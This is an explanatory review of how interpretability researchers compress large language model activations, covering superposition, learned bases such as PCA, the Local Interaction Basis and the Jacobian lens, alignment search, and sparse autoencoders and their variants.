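# Scaling Interpretability to Large Language Models by Compression: Learned Bases, Sparse Autoencoders and Their Evaluation

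## Why large models have to be compressed before they can be explained

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It consists of a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on enormous amounts of text until the predictions are good. The finished model can translate, write programs and hold a conversation, but its makers cannot tell from the numbers why it gave one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by finding the parts that produce it and showing how those parts work together.

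Large models are hard to explain because they contain so many numbers. The models that most people use have tens of billions of adjustable numbers or more, some of them over a trillion, and they compute up to millions more for every word they process. One family of methods handles this by compression. Researchers rewrite the model's internal numbers in terms of another set of parts, then study those parts instead. The new set may be smaller, sparser (only a few parts are in use at any moment), or easier to read. This rewriting can lose information, so it matters why researchers thought the original numbers weren't good enough to study directly.

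### What a transformer is made of

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector's length, called the model's width, is the same at every layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

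Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. In "Marie dropped her keys because she", it can carry information from the position of "Marie" to the position of "she". The MLP ("multilayer perceptron") block, also called the feed-forward block, then processes each token separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, using fixed weights, which measures how well the stream matches a pattern. A nonlinear function that mostly suppresses weak matches turns this sum into a single number, the neuron's value. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by this value and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a push in a fixed direction that the context switches on and off. If x is the incoming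 vector, aᵢ(x) the value of neuron i and wᵢ its output vector, the block adds Σ aᵢ(x) wᵢ to the stream.

Training sets a model's weights, or parameters, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, and it changes with the text, so explaining the activations on one prompt explains only how the model handles that prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call weights the most natural components for a global description, since they fix the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. But a weight between two units explains very little to someone who doesn't know what either unit represents, so most researchers have started with activations.

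In a dense model, every neuron computes its value for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP block with a set of smaller blocks, called experts, and a gating function that sends each token to a few of them. The number of parameters active for a token is therefore smaller than the total. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them for any one token.

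### How the numbers grow

Two technical reports contain enough detail to count neurons at very different sizes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of open models from about 1 billion to 379 billion parameters, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a Korean model of 688 billion. Multiplying layers by neurons per layer (and by experts, where there are any) gives these totals:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | MLP neurons | Neurons computed per token |
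|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, dense | 1.1 billion | 28 | 1,536 | 143,000 | all |
| K2-Horizon, dense | 34.8 billion | 64 | 5,120 | 1.7 million | all |
| K2-Horizon, mixture of experts | 379 billion | 61 | 6,144 | 20.1 million | 1.0 million |
| A.X K2, mixture of experts | 688 billion | 61 | 7,168 | 31.6 million | 1.1 million |

Some models are even larger. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), since updated to cover later systems, lists Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in January 2026, at one trillion parameters with 32 billion active. A trillion-parameter model with the same proportions as A.X K2 would have roughly 46 million neurons. A person who spent one minute on each neuron and worked 2,000 hours a year would need a little over a year for the smallest model in the table, fourteen years for the 34.8-billion-parameter model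 and more than 260 years for A.X K2.

From the first row of the table to the last, parameters grow more than 600-fold and neurons about 220-fold, while the number of layers only doubles and the width grows less than fivefold. So in the largest model, more than 31 million neurons add their outputs to a vector of 7,168 numbers, and everything one layer passes to the next has to fit in that vector.

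Ten billion parameters is a convenient dividing line between the models that researchers mostly study and the models that people mostly use. Much of the field's evidence comes from models well below it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the groups involved, notes that the work has relied heavily on small models such as GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. Models don't change in kind at ten billion parameters, though. The K2-Horizon family includes dense models of 9.0 billion and 34.8 billion parameters, which have the same kinds of parts, and a method that runs on the smaller one will run on the larger one with more compute. It isn't even obvious which side of the line mixture-of-experts models belong on, since one K2-Horizon model has 37.4 billion parameters but uses about 4.7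 billion per token. A result from a small model may well hold in a large one, but often nobody has checked, and the large model has more parts and more behaviours for which the result could fail.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers started with neurons, the obvious parts to study. They collected the inputs on which a neuron fired most strongly and looked for what those inputs had in common. Sometimes this worked very well, but quite often the inputs seemed unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In its own one-layer language model, with only 512 neurons, the paper reports one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. When one fires, an observer cannot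 tell which of its meanings applies, and the ambiguities multiply when an explanation involves several of them.

The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model gives features (properties of the input or of the computation) overlapping directions, and so can represent more features than it has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, there can be at most n exactly perpendicular directions, but if n is large, there can be vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

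Three features can share two dimensions if they point 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2). If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Measuring it along d₁ gives 1, and measuring it along d₂ or d₃ gives −½, which a neuron that cuts off negative values turns into zero. The model can therefore tell three features apart with two numbers. If the first two features are present together, each with strength 1, the activation is (½, √3/2), and measuring along d₁ or d₂ gives ½ instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together. Bricken and colleagues cite their group's earlier experiments with toy models, in which superposition emerged during training when the useful features were sparse in the data. The example also shows how polysemantic neurons would arise, because the first coordinate,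 inspected on its own, reacts to all three features.

If this is how models store things, the remedy is to stop looking along the coordinates and search for the directions. Bricken and colleagues write each activation as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are directions and fᵢ(x) is how strongly direction i is present. The list of directions, the dictionary, is longer than x itself. Normally that would make the problem hopeless, because there are more unknowns than equations. What rescues it is the demand that nearly all of the fᵢ(x) be zero for any given x. In its exact form the problem is still too hard to compute at scale, so researchers settle for approximations, of which the sparse autoencoder became the best known.

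Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as a small counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. In it, exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token exactly in one case out of four, and in the rest three tokens are equally likely. The average loss (the prediction error that training reduces) is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition. The team had tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons could fire at once, in the extreme case just one. The neurons were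 still hard to interpret, which is part of why the team turned to decomposing models that were already trained.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two other observations that counted against neurons: representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and a single fact seemed to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap re-examined the case against neurons and found it weaker than the field had assumed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. But for most of the time the compression methods were being developed, few in the field doubted that neurons were the wrong unit.

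### From parts to mechanisms

Finding better parts is only the first step in explaining a model. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. A fourth step, connecting the parts into mechanisms, is worth treating separately, because we can know what each part does without knowing how the model gets from a question to an answer.

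Suppose a researcher decomposes the activations of a model that writes French and obtains thousands of unnamed directions. One is strong on feminine nouns and nearly absent elsewhere, so she describes it as "feminine noun". She then connects it to later parts of the model by tracing which ones depend on it, and finds some that raise the probability of feminine adjective endings. To validate this account, she removes the direction while the model runs. If the label and the link are right, adjectives should stop agreeing with feminine nouns, and the rest of the text should stay much the same.

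When the check fails, the label, the supposed link or the decomposition itself may be wrong. If the decomposition is wrong, the work starts over with different parts. The field has repeated this cycle several times, with neurons, with directions from classical statistics, and with the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues give criteria for a good set of parts. People should be able to say when each part is active and what it does downstream, and the two descriptions should agree. Together, the parts should account for a sizeable share of what the block does, measured by how well the model still predicts text.

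### Short descriptions, in two senses

Lee Sharkey, the review's first author and an early developer of sparse autoencoders for this purpose, had proposed a more general standard in a 2024 research agenda. A list of all a network's weights would be perfectly accurate but useless as an explanation, in Sharkey's view because it is far too long and contains no meanings. He therefore separated a network's mathematical description, the set of unlabelled objects into which someone has divided it, from its semantic description, the words and concepts needed to say what those objects do. Each description can vary in accuracy and length. A good decomposition shortens both for a given accuracy.

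By this standard, Sharkey judged the older candidates inadequate. Neurons make the mathematical description too long and the semantic description even longer, because every polysemantic neuron needs a list of unrelated meanings. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the variation in the data each one captures. Dropping the minor ones arguably shortens the mathematical description, but the remaining directions are also polysemantic. Superposition would explain this, since methods that reduce dimensions cannot return more directions than the data has dimensions, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

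Polytopes have the opposite problem. If each neuron is either off or responds linearly, the network acts as one linear map within any region of inputs where the same neurons are on. These regions, called polytopes, describe the network's behaviour exactly, but there can be too many to name, since thirty neurons already allow up to a billion on-off patterns.

Sparse autoencoders did best in his comparison. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many latents (the learned units of the dictionary) at once. The latents seemed to have clearer meanings than neurons or SVD directions. The method appeared to work, but he conceded that he had no formal reason why sparse parts should have short semantic descriptions.

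Readers of the agenda soon asked in what sense a dictionary is short, given that it has more entries than the activation has numbers. The dictionary shortens the description of each input's activation, but it must first be learned and stored. One activation of width 7,168, at 16 bits per number, takes about 115,000 bits. Suppose a dictionary of 16 million latents can rebuild it from 100 of them. Identifying each latent takes 24 bits and recording its strength takes perhaps 16, so the new description needs about 4,000 bits, less than a twenty-fifth of the original. Yet the directions in that dictionary add up to some 115 billion numbers for a single layer.

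Sharkey answered that the thing to be described is the network together with the data it processes. A new text mostly combines parts that researchers have already described, so with enough texts the dictionary shortens the description by more than its own length. This also rules out an extreme case that one critic had raised, a dictionary with one latent for every input, which would be as sparse as possible but would have to grow with every new text. *Interpretability as Compression* makes the idea a formal criterion by treating an autoencoder as a code for transmitting activations and counting the length of the message. It confirms the critic's worry that optimising for reconstruction and sparsity alone favours extremely wide and sparse dictionaries. Sharkey later extended description length from activations to weights, in a paper he discusses in episode *41* of the podcast AXRP (2025).

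### Is a large model too complex to explain?

All of this assumes that a large model has a description short enough to be useful. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) denies this. The commentary appeared two months after Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It compares language models to the weather and to human minds, which scientists do not explain molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron. It also argues that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If the weights could be compressed that much, by a factor of a billion, the model itself could presumably have been far smaller. Geoffrey Hinton made the same point about image recognition in 2018, when he said that if there were simple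 rules for spotting a pedestrian, engineers would have solved the problem long before.

The commentary adds that compression discards the wrong parts of a model, because much of a model handles cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones. It also argues that the labour of interpretation is unlikely to scale. A DeepMind team spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that seemed to carry it out. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

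The size of large models is a strong argument against hoping for an explanation that is both complete and short, and some people sympathetic to the research accept it. One commenter on Sharkey's agenda estimated that a full manual for a ten-terabyte model would also run to about ten terabytes, or ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might reduce that to a hundred thousand books, because readers already know a great deal. For example, "These neurons recall the capitals of countries" is a short description of something that takes many weights to store, because the reader can supply the capitals.

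An explanation can be useful even if it is too long to read in full. Engineers can find out why a program crashed without reading all of the operating system's source code. An explanation can be local, covering only what the model did on one prompt. Mixture-of-experts models are easier to explain locally than their size suggests, because A.X K2 computes fewer neurons per token than the dense model K2-Horizon, which has a twentieth as many parameters. An explanation can also be partial. Sharkey suggested that checking a model for deception might require understanding 0.0001 per cent of the network, a figure he meant only as an illustration, whereas other uses would require understanding nearly all of it. In a model with 31.6 million neurons, 0.0001 per cent is about thirty neurons.

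People also don't have to do all the reading themselves. Software can divide the model into parts, other language models can label them, and a researcher can look up the few that matter for a given question. For the first step, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. One researcher who worked on it thought the engineering for full coverage was feasible, but he was less sure that anyone would recognise the structures they were looking for in what he expected to be "a tremendously large sparse network where each node does some really boring tiny thing".

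These replies answer the point about length better than the point about rare cases. An explanation of one prompt covers only that prompt. Studying a millionth of a network requires knowing which millionth to study, and a behaviour that almost never occurs gives little sign of where to look. A dictionary trained to reconstruct typical activations from a few latents will also tend to do worst on atypical ones. The reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce, may therefore contain the cases that a safety researcher most wants to see.

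## Learned bases: rotating and projecting activations

The simplest way to rewrite an activation is to change the axes along which researchers measure it. For an activation x with d numbers, they choose a matrix R with at most d rows and study z = Rx, where each row of R gives one new coordinate. If R has d independent rows, z has as many numbers as x and the inverse matrix recovers x exactly, so researchers hope only that the new coordinates are easier to read. With fewer rows, R also projects the activation onto a smaller space and discards the part outside it. At a width of 7,168, R holds at most 51 million numbers per layer, less than a two-thousandth of the number in the earlier example's 16-million-latent dictionary. The methods differ in how they choose R.

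### Bases fitted to the activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from a large sample of activations and computes their covariance matrix C, which records how the coordinates vary together. The first principal component is the unit vector u that maximises uᵀCu, the variance of the activations along u. Each later component maximises the same quantity among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Projecting the centred activations onto the span of the first k components gives the smallest average squared error of any projection onto a k-dimensional subspace, which is why PCA is the standard way to compress data linearly.

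Principal component analysis (PCA) can be computed with singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any matrix M into UΣVᵀ. U and V have perpendicular columns, and Σ holds the non-negative singular values in descending order. If the rows of M are centred activations, the columns of V are the principal components. Researchers can also apply SVD to a weight matrix. The first columns of V are then the input directions that the matrix amplifies most, and they depend only on the model's weights, not on a sample of text.

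Two other methods drop the requirement that directions be perpendicular. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of activations by a product of two matrices, WH, with no negative entries in either, again minimising squared error. Its parts cannot cancel each other, which often makes them easier to recognise. NMF needs non-negative data, so it suits the outputs of ReLU neurons but not the residual stream. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for coordinates that are as statistically independent as possible. It rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, then searches for the rotation whose coordinates have distributions least like a bell curve. A feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong has such a distribution, so ICA comes closest of these methods to a search for sparse features.

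When fitted to activations, all of these methods ignore how the model uses those activations later. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1, and the next layer multiplies the first by zero. PCA with a single direction keeps the first coordinate, which has 99 per cent of the variance, and discards the second, which is the only one the next layer uses. Superposition causes a different failure. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart, if the features occur one at a time, equally often and equally strongly, the activations vary equally in every direction of the plane, so PCA cannot distinguish one axis from another.

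### A basis chosen by what the next layer uses

The first of these failures looks fixable, since a model's gradients show which directions matter downstream. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, built a basis from them at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their tool is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry (i, j) gives the change in output i per small change in input j. They start at the last layer, where they apply only centring and PCA, and work backwards. At each earlier layer they

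1. centre the activations, rotate them onto their principal components, drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the rest to variance 1;
2. compute, for many tokens, the Jacobian from this layer to the coordinates already chosen for the next one, stack these Jacobians into one tall matrix and take its SVD;
3. rotate onto the columns of V, drop directions whose singular value is almost zero, and multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value.

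The first step rescales all directions to the same variance, so the SVD ranks them by their effect on the next layer. In the two-coordinate example, the coordinate with variance 100 would get a singular value of zero and drop out. The rotation should also make each direction interact with only a few in the next layer, though the team had no proof that it gives the sparsest interactions.

The method partly worked on toy models. In five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113, the researchers counted about 14 irrelevant directions in the middle layer's PCA bases and three in the new ones, but the new directions were no more likely to have a single meaning. The clearest success came from a small image classifier, where the method found one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several. When the researchers set the activation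 along that direction to the typical value for the image's true category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, which is good evidence that they had labelled the direction correctly.

The method worked poorly on language models. In GPT-2 small, which has 85 million parameters without its embeddings, the first four directions mostly tracked the token's position in the text, and most of the others made little sense. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that label did not fit the inputs on which the direction was moderately active. Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions between directions, but this raised prediction error by an amount they called relatively large, and the PCA basis did almost as well. Results were somewhat better on a model with 1 million parameters, for which the team could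 use more data. They doubted that more data would make the method work on GPT-2 small, because even a comparable gain would have left too many interactions to interpret. They guessed that their starting assumption was wrong, and that a language model's features do not fit into a basis with no more directions than the activation space has dimensions.

### Rotating until a swap works

Distributed alignment search requires much less of a basis. The researcher first writes down an algorithm the model might be using, then looks for where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables, and can leave the rest of the activation unexplained. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where".

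In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes if a price lay between two bounds and no otherwise, which it did correctly 85 per cent of the time. One candidate algorithm computes two true-or-false variables, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and answers yes if both are true. Suppose the first input has a price of $3 and bounds of $4 and $9, and the second has a price of $8 and bounds of $2 and $5. The right answer to both is no. But copying the value of "above the lower bound" from the second input into the first makes both variables true, so the algorithm answers yes. If Alpaca stores that variable in some subspace of its activations, copying the contents of the subspace from the second run into the first should also change its answer from no to yes.

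To find the subspace, researchers freeze the model and train a rotation matrix, which for Alpaca has 4,096 rows and columns. They rotate both activations, exchange a block of coordinates, rotate back, and run the rest of the model. Gradient descent then adjusts the matrix to bring the model's answer closer to the algorithm's. In earlier versions of the method, researchers had to try different block sizes by hand. Wu and colleagues also learned the block size during training, and the successful blocks took up 5 to 10 per cent of the coordinates. This is roughly 200 to 400 dimensions for a single true-or-false variable, so the subspace is hardly a minimal description of that variable.

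Their score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. The team trained a separate rotation at each of many token positions in seven layers, and these are the best scores found anywhere:

| Candidate algorithm | Best accuracy under swaps |
|---|---|
| Check the lower bound as a separate variable | 0.90 |
| Check both bounds as separate variables | 0.86 |
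| Compare the price with the midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| Store the whole range as one variable | 0.72 |

All four algorithms solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish them. A random rotation scores about 0.50 for the first two and 0.60 for the others, so the rejected algorithms did only a little better than chance. The learned rotation also generalized, scoring 0.95 on a range of $2.51 to $5.51 after training only on prices between $5.49 and $8.49.

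A rotation trained to make swaps succeed could do so by accident. To check for this, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. Scores reached 0.69, about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero on the new conditions. Restricting the search to rotations matters because sufficiently flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm to a network. The method can only test algorithms that someone has already thought of, and those that passed cover only two variables in a task the researchers designed, not the rest of what Alpaca computes.

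### Reading activations as words

The Jacobian lens needs no such hypothesis because it uses the model's own vocabulary as labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the lens to find which words a middle-layer activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

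For a single input, the answer lies in the Jacobian from that layer to the last one. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) showed in open models as large as Llama 3.3 70B that a linear map can describe the computation locally, around one input. That map changes with every input, however, and mixes the general meaning of a direction with its use in one sentence. The lens therefore averages the Jacobians over a thousand prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards:

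J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h and h_final are the residual stream at the chosen layer and after the last layer. J is a d × d matrix, computed once for each layer. To read an activation, researchers compute Jh, normalise it and multiply it by the model's unembedding matrix, which normally turns the final vector into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. An older method, the logit lens, skips J, as if every layer used the same coordinates. The two methods agree in the last few layers but differ in earlier ones.

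When Claude models process the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own lens direction, so the team could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation without changing the rest. This changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unstated concept for a random alternative produced the answer matching that alternative in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic has not published the sizes of these models.

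The same work gives the best evidence that variance is a poor guide to function. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each unspoken concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept, without using the lens. They split this direction into a part made of up to 25 lens directions, which held 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, against 28 per cent for the remainder, and most of the remainder's effect vanished when the team held the lens coordinates fixed. Some of this advantage is built in, since the lens selects directions for their effect on output. Still, a method that ranked directions by variance would have put the remainder first, even though it had less effect on the answer.

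The lens covers only some of the computation. A few lens directions can reconstruct at most 10 per cent of an activation's variance. In one test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

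Outside tests have given mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic had requested, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and judged the lens useful but limited. *J-Lens*, a replication attempt, found that the plain logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters. It fitted its lenses on 30 sequences of text, and refitting the small model's lenses on 150 changed little. Even 150 sequences is far short of a thousand, and both models are tiny, so the result is more a warning about small models than a refutation.

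Two refinements followed within months. *R-Lens* traces the noise in early layers to errors that build up as gradients pass backwards through the model, and reduces them by treating some factors, such as the normalisation, as constants. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the original lens did not show it until layer 14. Its advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, and it had none on the smallest models tested. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates*, adds a remedy for noisy positions in the text. It groups each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians, again into a single matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly serve to exclude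 the bad clusters. In their tests it revealed unspoken intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but they called this result preliminary.

### Where d directions run out

The Local Interaction Basis probably failed because linear readings cannot fully separate more features than the space has dimensions, and better gradients cannot remove that limit. Suppose m features have directions v₁ to vₘ in a d-dimensional space, and a researcher wants m linear readings r₁ to rₘ, each of which responds only to its own feature. Then rᵢ · vⱼ must be 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. If the readings are the rows of a matrix R and the feature directions are the columns of a matrix V, then RV must be the m × m identity, which has rank m. But R has only d columns, so RV has rank at most d, and m cannot exceed d. With more than d features, at least some readings must also respond to other features,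 whichever axes one chooses.

The Jacobian lens has this problem too. Its matrix is d × d, but the vocabulary has more than d tokens, so the token scores overlap. To list the concepts present in an activation, Gurnee and colleagues had to search for a small set of lens directions that together reconstructed it. This search is nonlinear and, like overcomplete dictionaries, relies on few concepts being present at once.

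A linear basis works well for questions about a few variables at a time, even in very large models. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, fitting a Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per output coordinate for each prompt. For a model of width 5,120 and a thousand prompts, that is about 5 million passes, but the lens only has to be fitted once. Reading an activation afterwards takes little more than a matrix multiplication, which is fast enough to do while the model is generating text. The public collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes fitted lenses for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters.

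## How a sparse autoencoder works

Separating more features than an activation has dimensions requires a nonlinear step. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a long list of directions and a fast way to find the few present in any given activation.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder takes an activation x and returns one number for each latent. The decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation x̂ of the activation. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, which became the baseline for later work,

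f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here b_dec is a constant vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Each row of W_enc is the pattern that one latent responds to, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each column of W_dec is that latent's direction dᵢ in the dictionary. A latent's pattern and direction can differ. When two latents have similar directions, training can make their patterns less alike, so that each responds less to the other's feature. Neel Nanda, who published a replication alongside the paper, found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's pattern and its direction.

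To train the autoencoder, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, collect its activations at one layer, and adjust the weights and biases to reduce the average of

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all the latents, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The goal is to limit L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Researchers use L1 instead because it has a usable gradient.

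The substitute penalty, which sums the latents' strengths, can fall without fewer latents being active. Halving every latent's strength and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping every direction at length 1. Later versions multiply each latent's strength by the length of its direction before adding them up.

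This loss has no term for meaning or for what the model does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the model's output can then serve as an independent check.

### One activation, step by step

The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the dictionary is d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2) and d₃ = (−½, −√3/2), and the encoder uses the same three vectors as its patterns, with no biases, so that fᵢ(x) = ReLU(dᵢ · x). Each feature has strength 1 when present.

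| Features present | Activation x | Dot products | Latents after ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| First and second | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | (¼, √3/4) |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

With one feature present, ReLU removes the two negative readings and the reconstruction is exact. With two, the right latents fire, but each feature lowers the other's reading by ½, so both are reconstructed at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as if no feature were present, so no method could recover the features from it.

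Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the reconstruction of pairs, but single features would then be reconstructed at double strength. No choice of weights and biases in a ReLU encoder makes the first latent equal 1 whenever its feature is present, alone or with one other, and 0 otherwise. The activation still contains the information about the pair, since d₁ + d₂ is the sparsest combination with positive strengths that produces it, and a slower, iterative method would find it. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods and decided against them, partly because a simple encoder scales better to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model cannot access, whereas a one-pass encoder works much like the model's own MLP blocks.

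The encoder therefore depends on features rarely occurring together. If each of the three features is independently present 1 per cent of the time, only about one in a hundred activations with any feature have more than one. If each is present half the time, four in seven do, and the encoder is wrong on most of the activations that have any feature.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also distorts features that occur alone. Suppose a single feature has amplitude a, and the autoencoder has a latent with exactly the right direction. If the latent takes the value f, the loss is

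(a − f)² + λf

The loss has slope −2(a − f) + λ, so the best latent value f for amplitude a is a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of λ = 1 and a = 1. A perfect reconstruction then has a loss of 1, while a latent value of ½ has a loss of ¾, so training pushes the latent value below the true amplitude. They call this systematic underestimate shrinkage.

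In this simple case, every active latent loses the same amount, so weak features lose the largest fraction of their amplitude. With λ = 1, an amplitude of 10 becomes 9.5, and an amplitude of 0.6 becomes 0.1. Ranking latents by strength, or raising an alarm when one crosses a threshold, therefore relies on biased values.

Shrinkage is easy to test for in a trained autoencoder. Researchers keep the same latents active on each input and adjust only their strengths to reconstruct the activation as well as possible. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), this adjustment closed 91 per cent of an L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average. In an autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty, the strengths did not change on average.

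Correcting the strengths afterwards only partly fixes the problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained L1 autoencoder for a one-layer model, froze its directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction much less than their own method did. They concluded that the L1 penalty also causes the autoencoder to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

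### Better ways to choose the active latents

The ReLU encoder determines in a single step which latents are active and how strong they are. Most of its successors separate these two operations, and they differ mainly in how they select the active latents.

| Type | Researchers fix | Training learns | Known trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | λ | Encoder, decoder | Shrinkage |
| Gated | λ | Also a separate scale and offset for measuring strength | Half as much compute again per training step |
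| TopK | k latents for every token | Encoder, decoder | Same budget for easy and hard tokens |
| BatchTopK | An average of k per token | Encoder, decoder | Needs a separate threshold after training |
| JumpReLU | λ and a window width | Also a threshold for each latent | Some latents fire very often |
| Matryoshka | Several nested dictionary sizes | One dictionary that works at each size | Some accuracy at full size |

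**Gated.** The encoder has two paths:

f(x) = 1[W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor is a gate, which is 1 or 0 for each latent. The second measures strength, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's path, so it no longer shrinks the strengths. To save weights, the two paths use the same pattern for each latent and differ only in scale and offset. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 passes back no gradient, so training adds a second task of reconstructing the activation from the values entering the gate, using a frozen copy of the decoder. This task accounts for the extra compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and gave the L1 autoencoders 50 per cent more latents to match the compute. At many of the places they tested in these models, gated autoencoders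 still needed only half as many active latents for the same fidelity.

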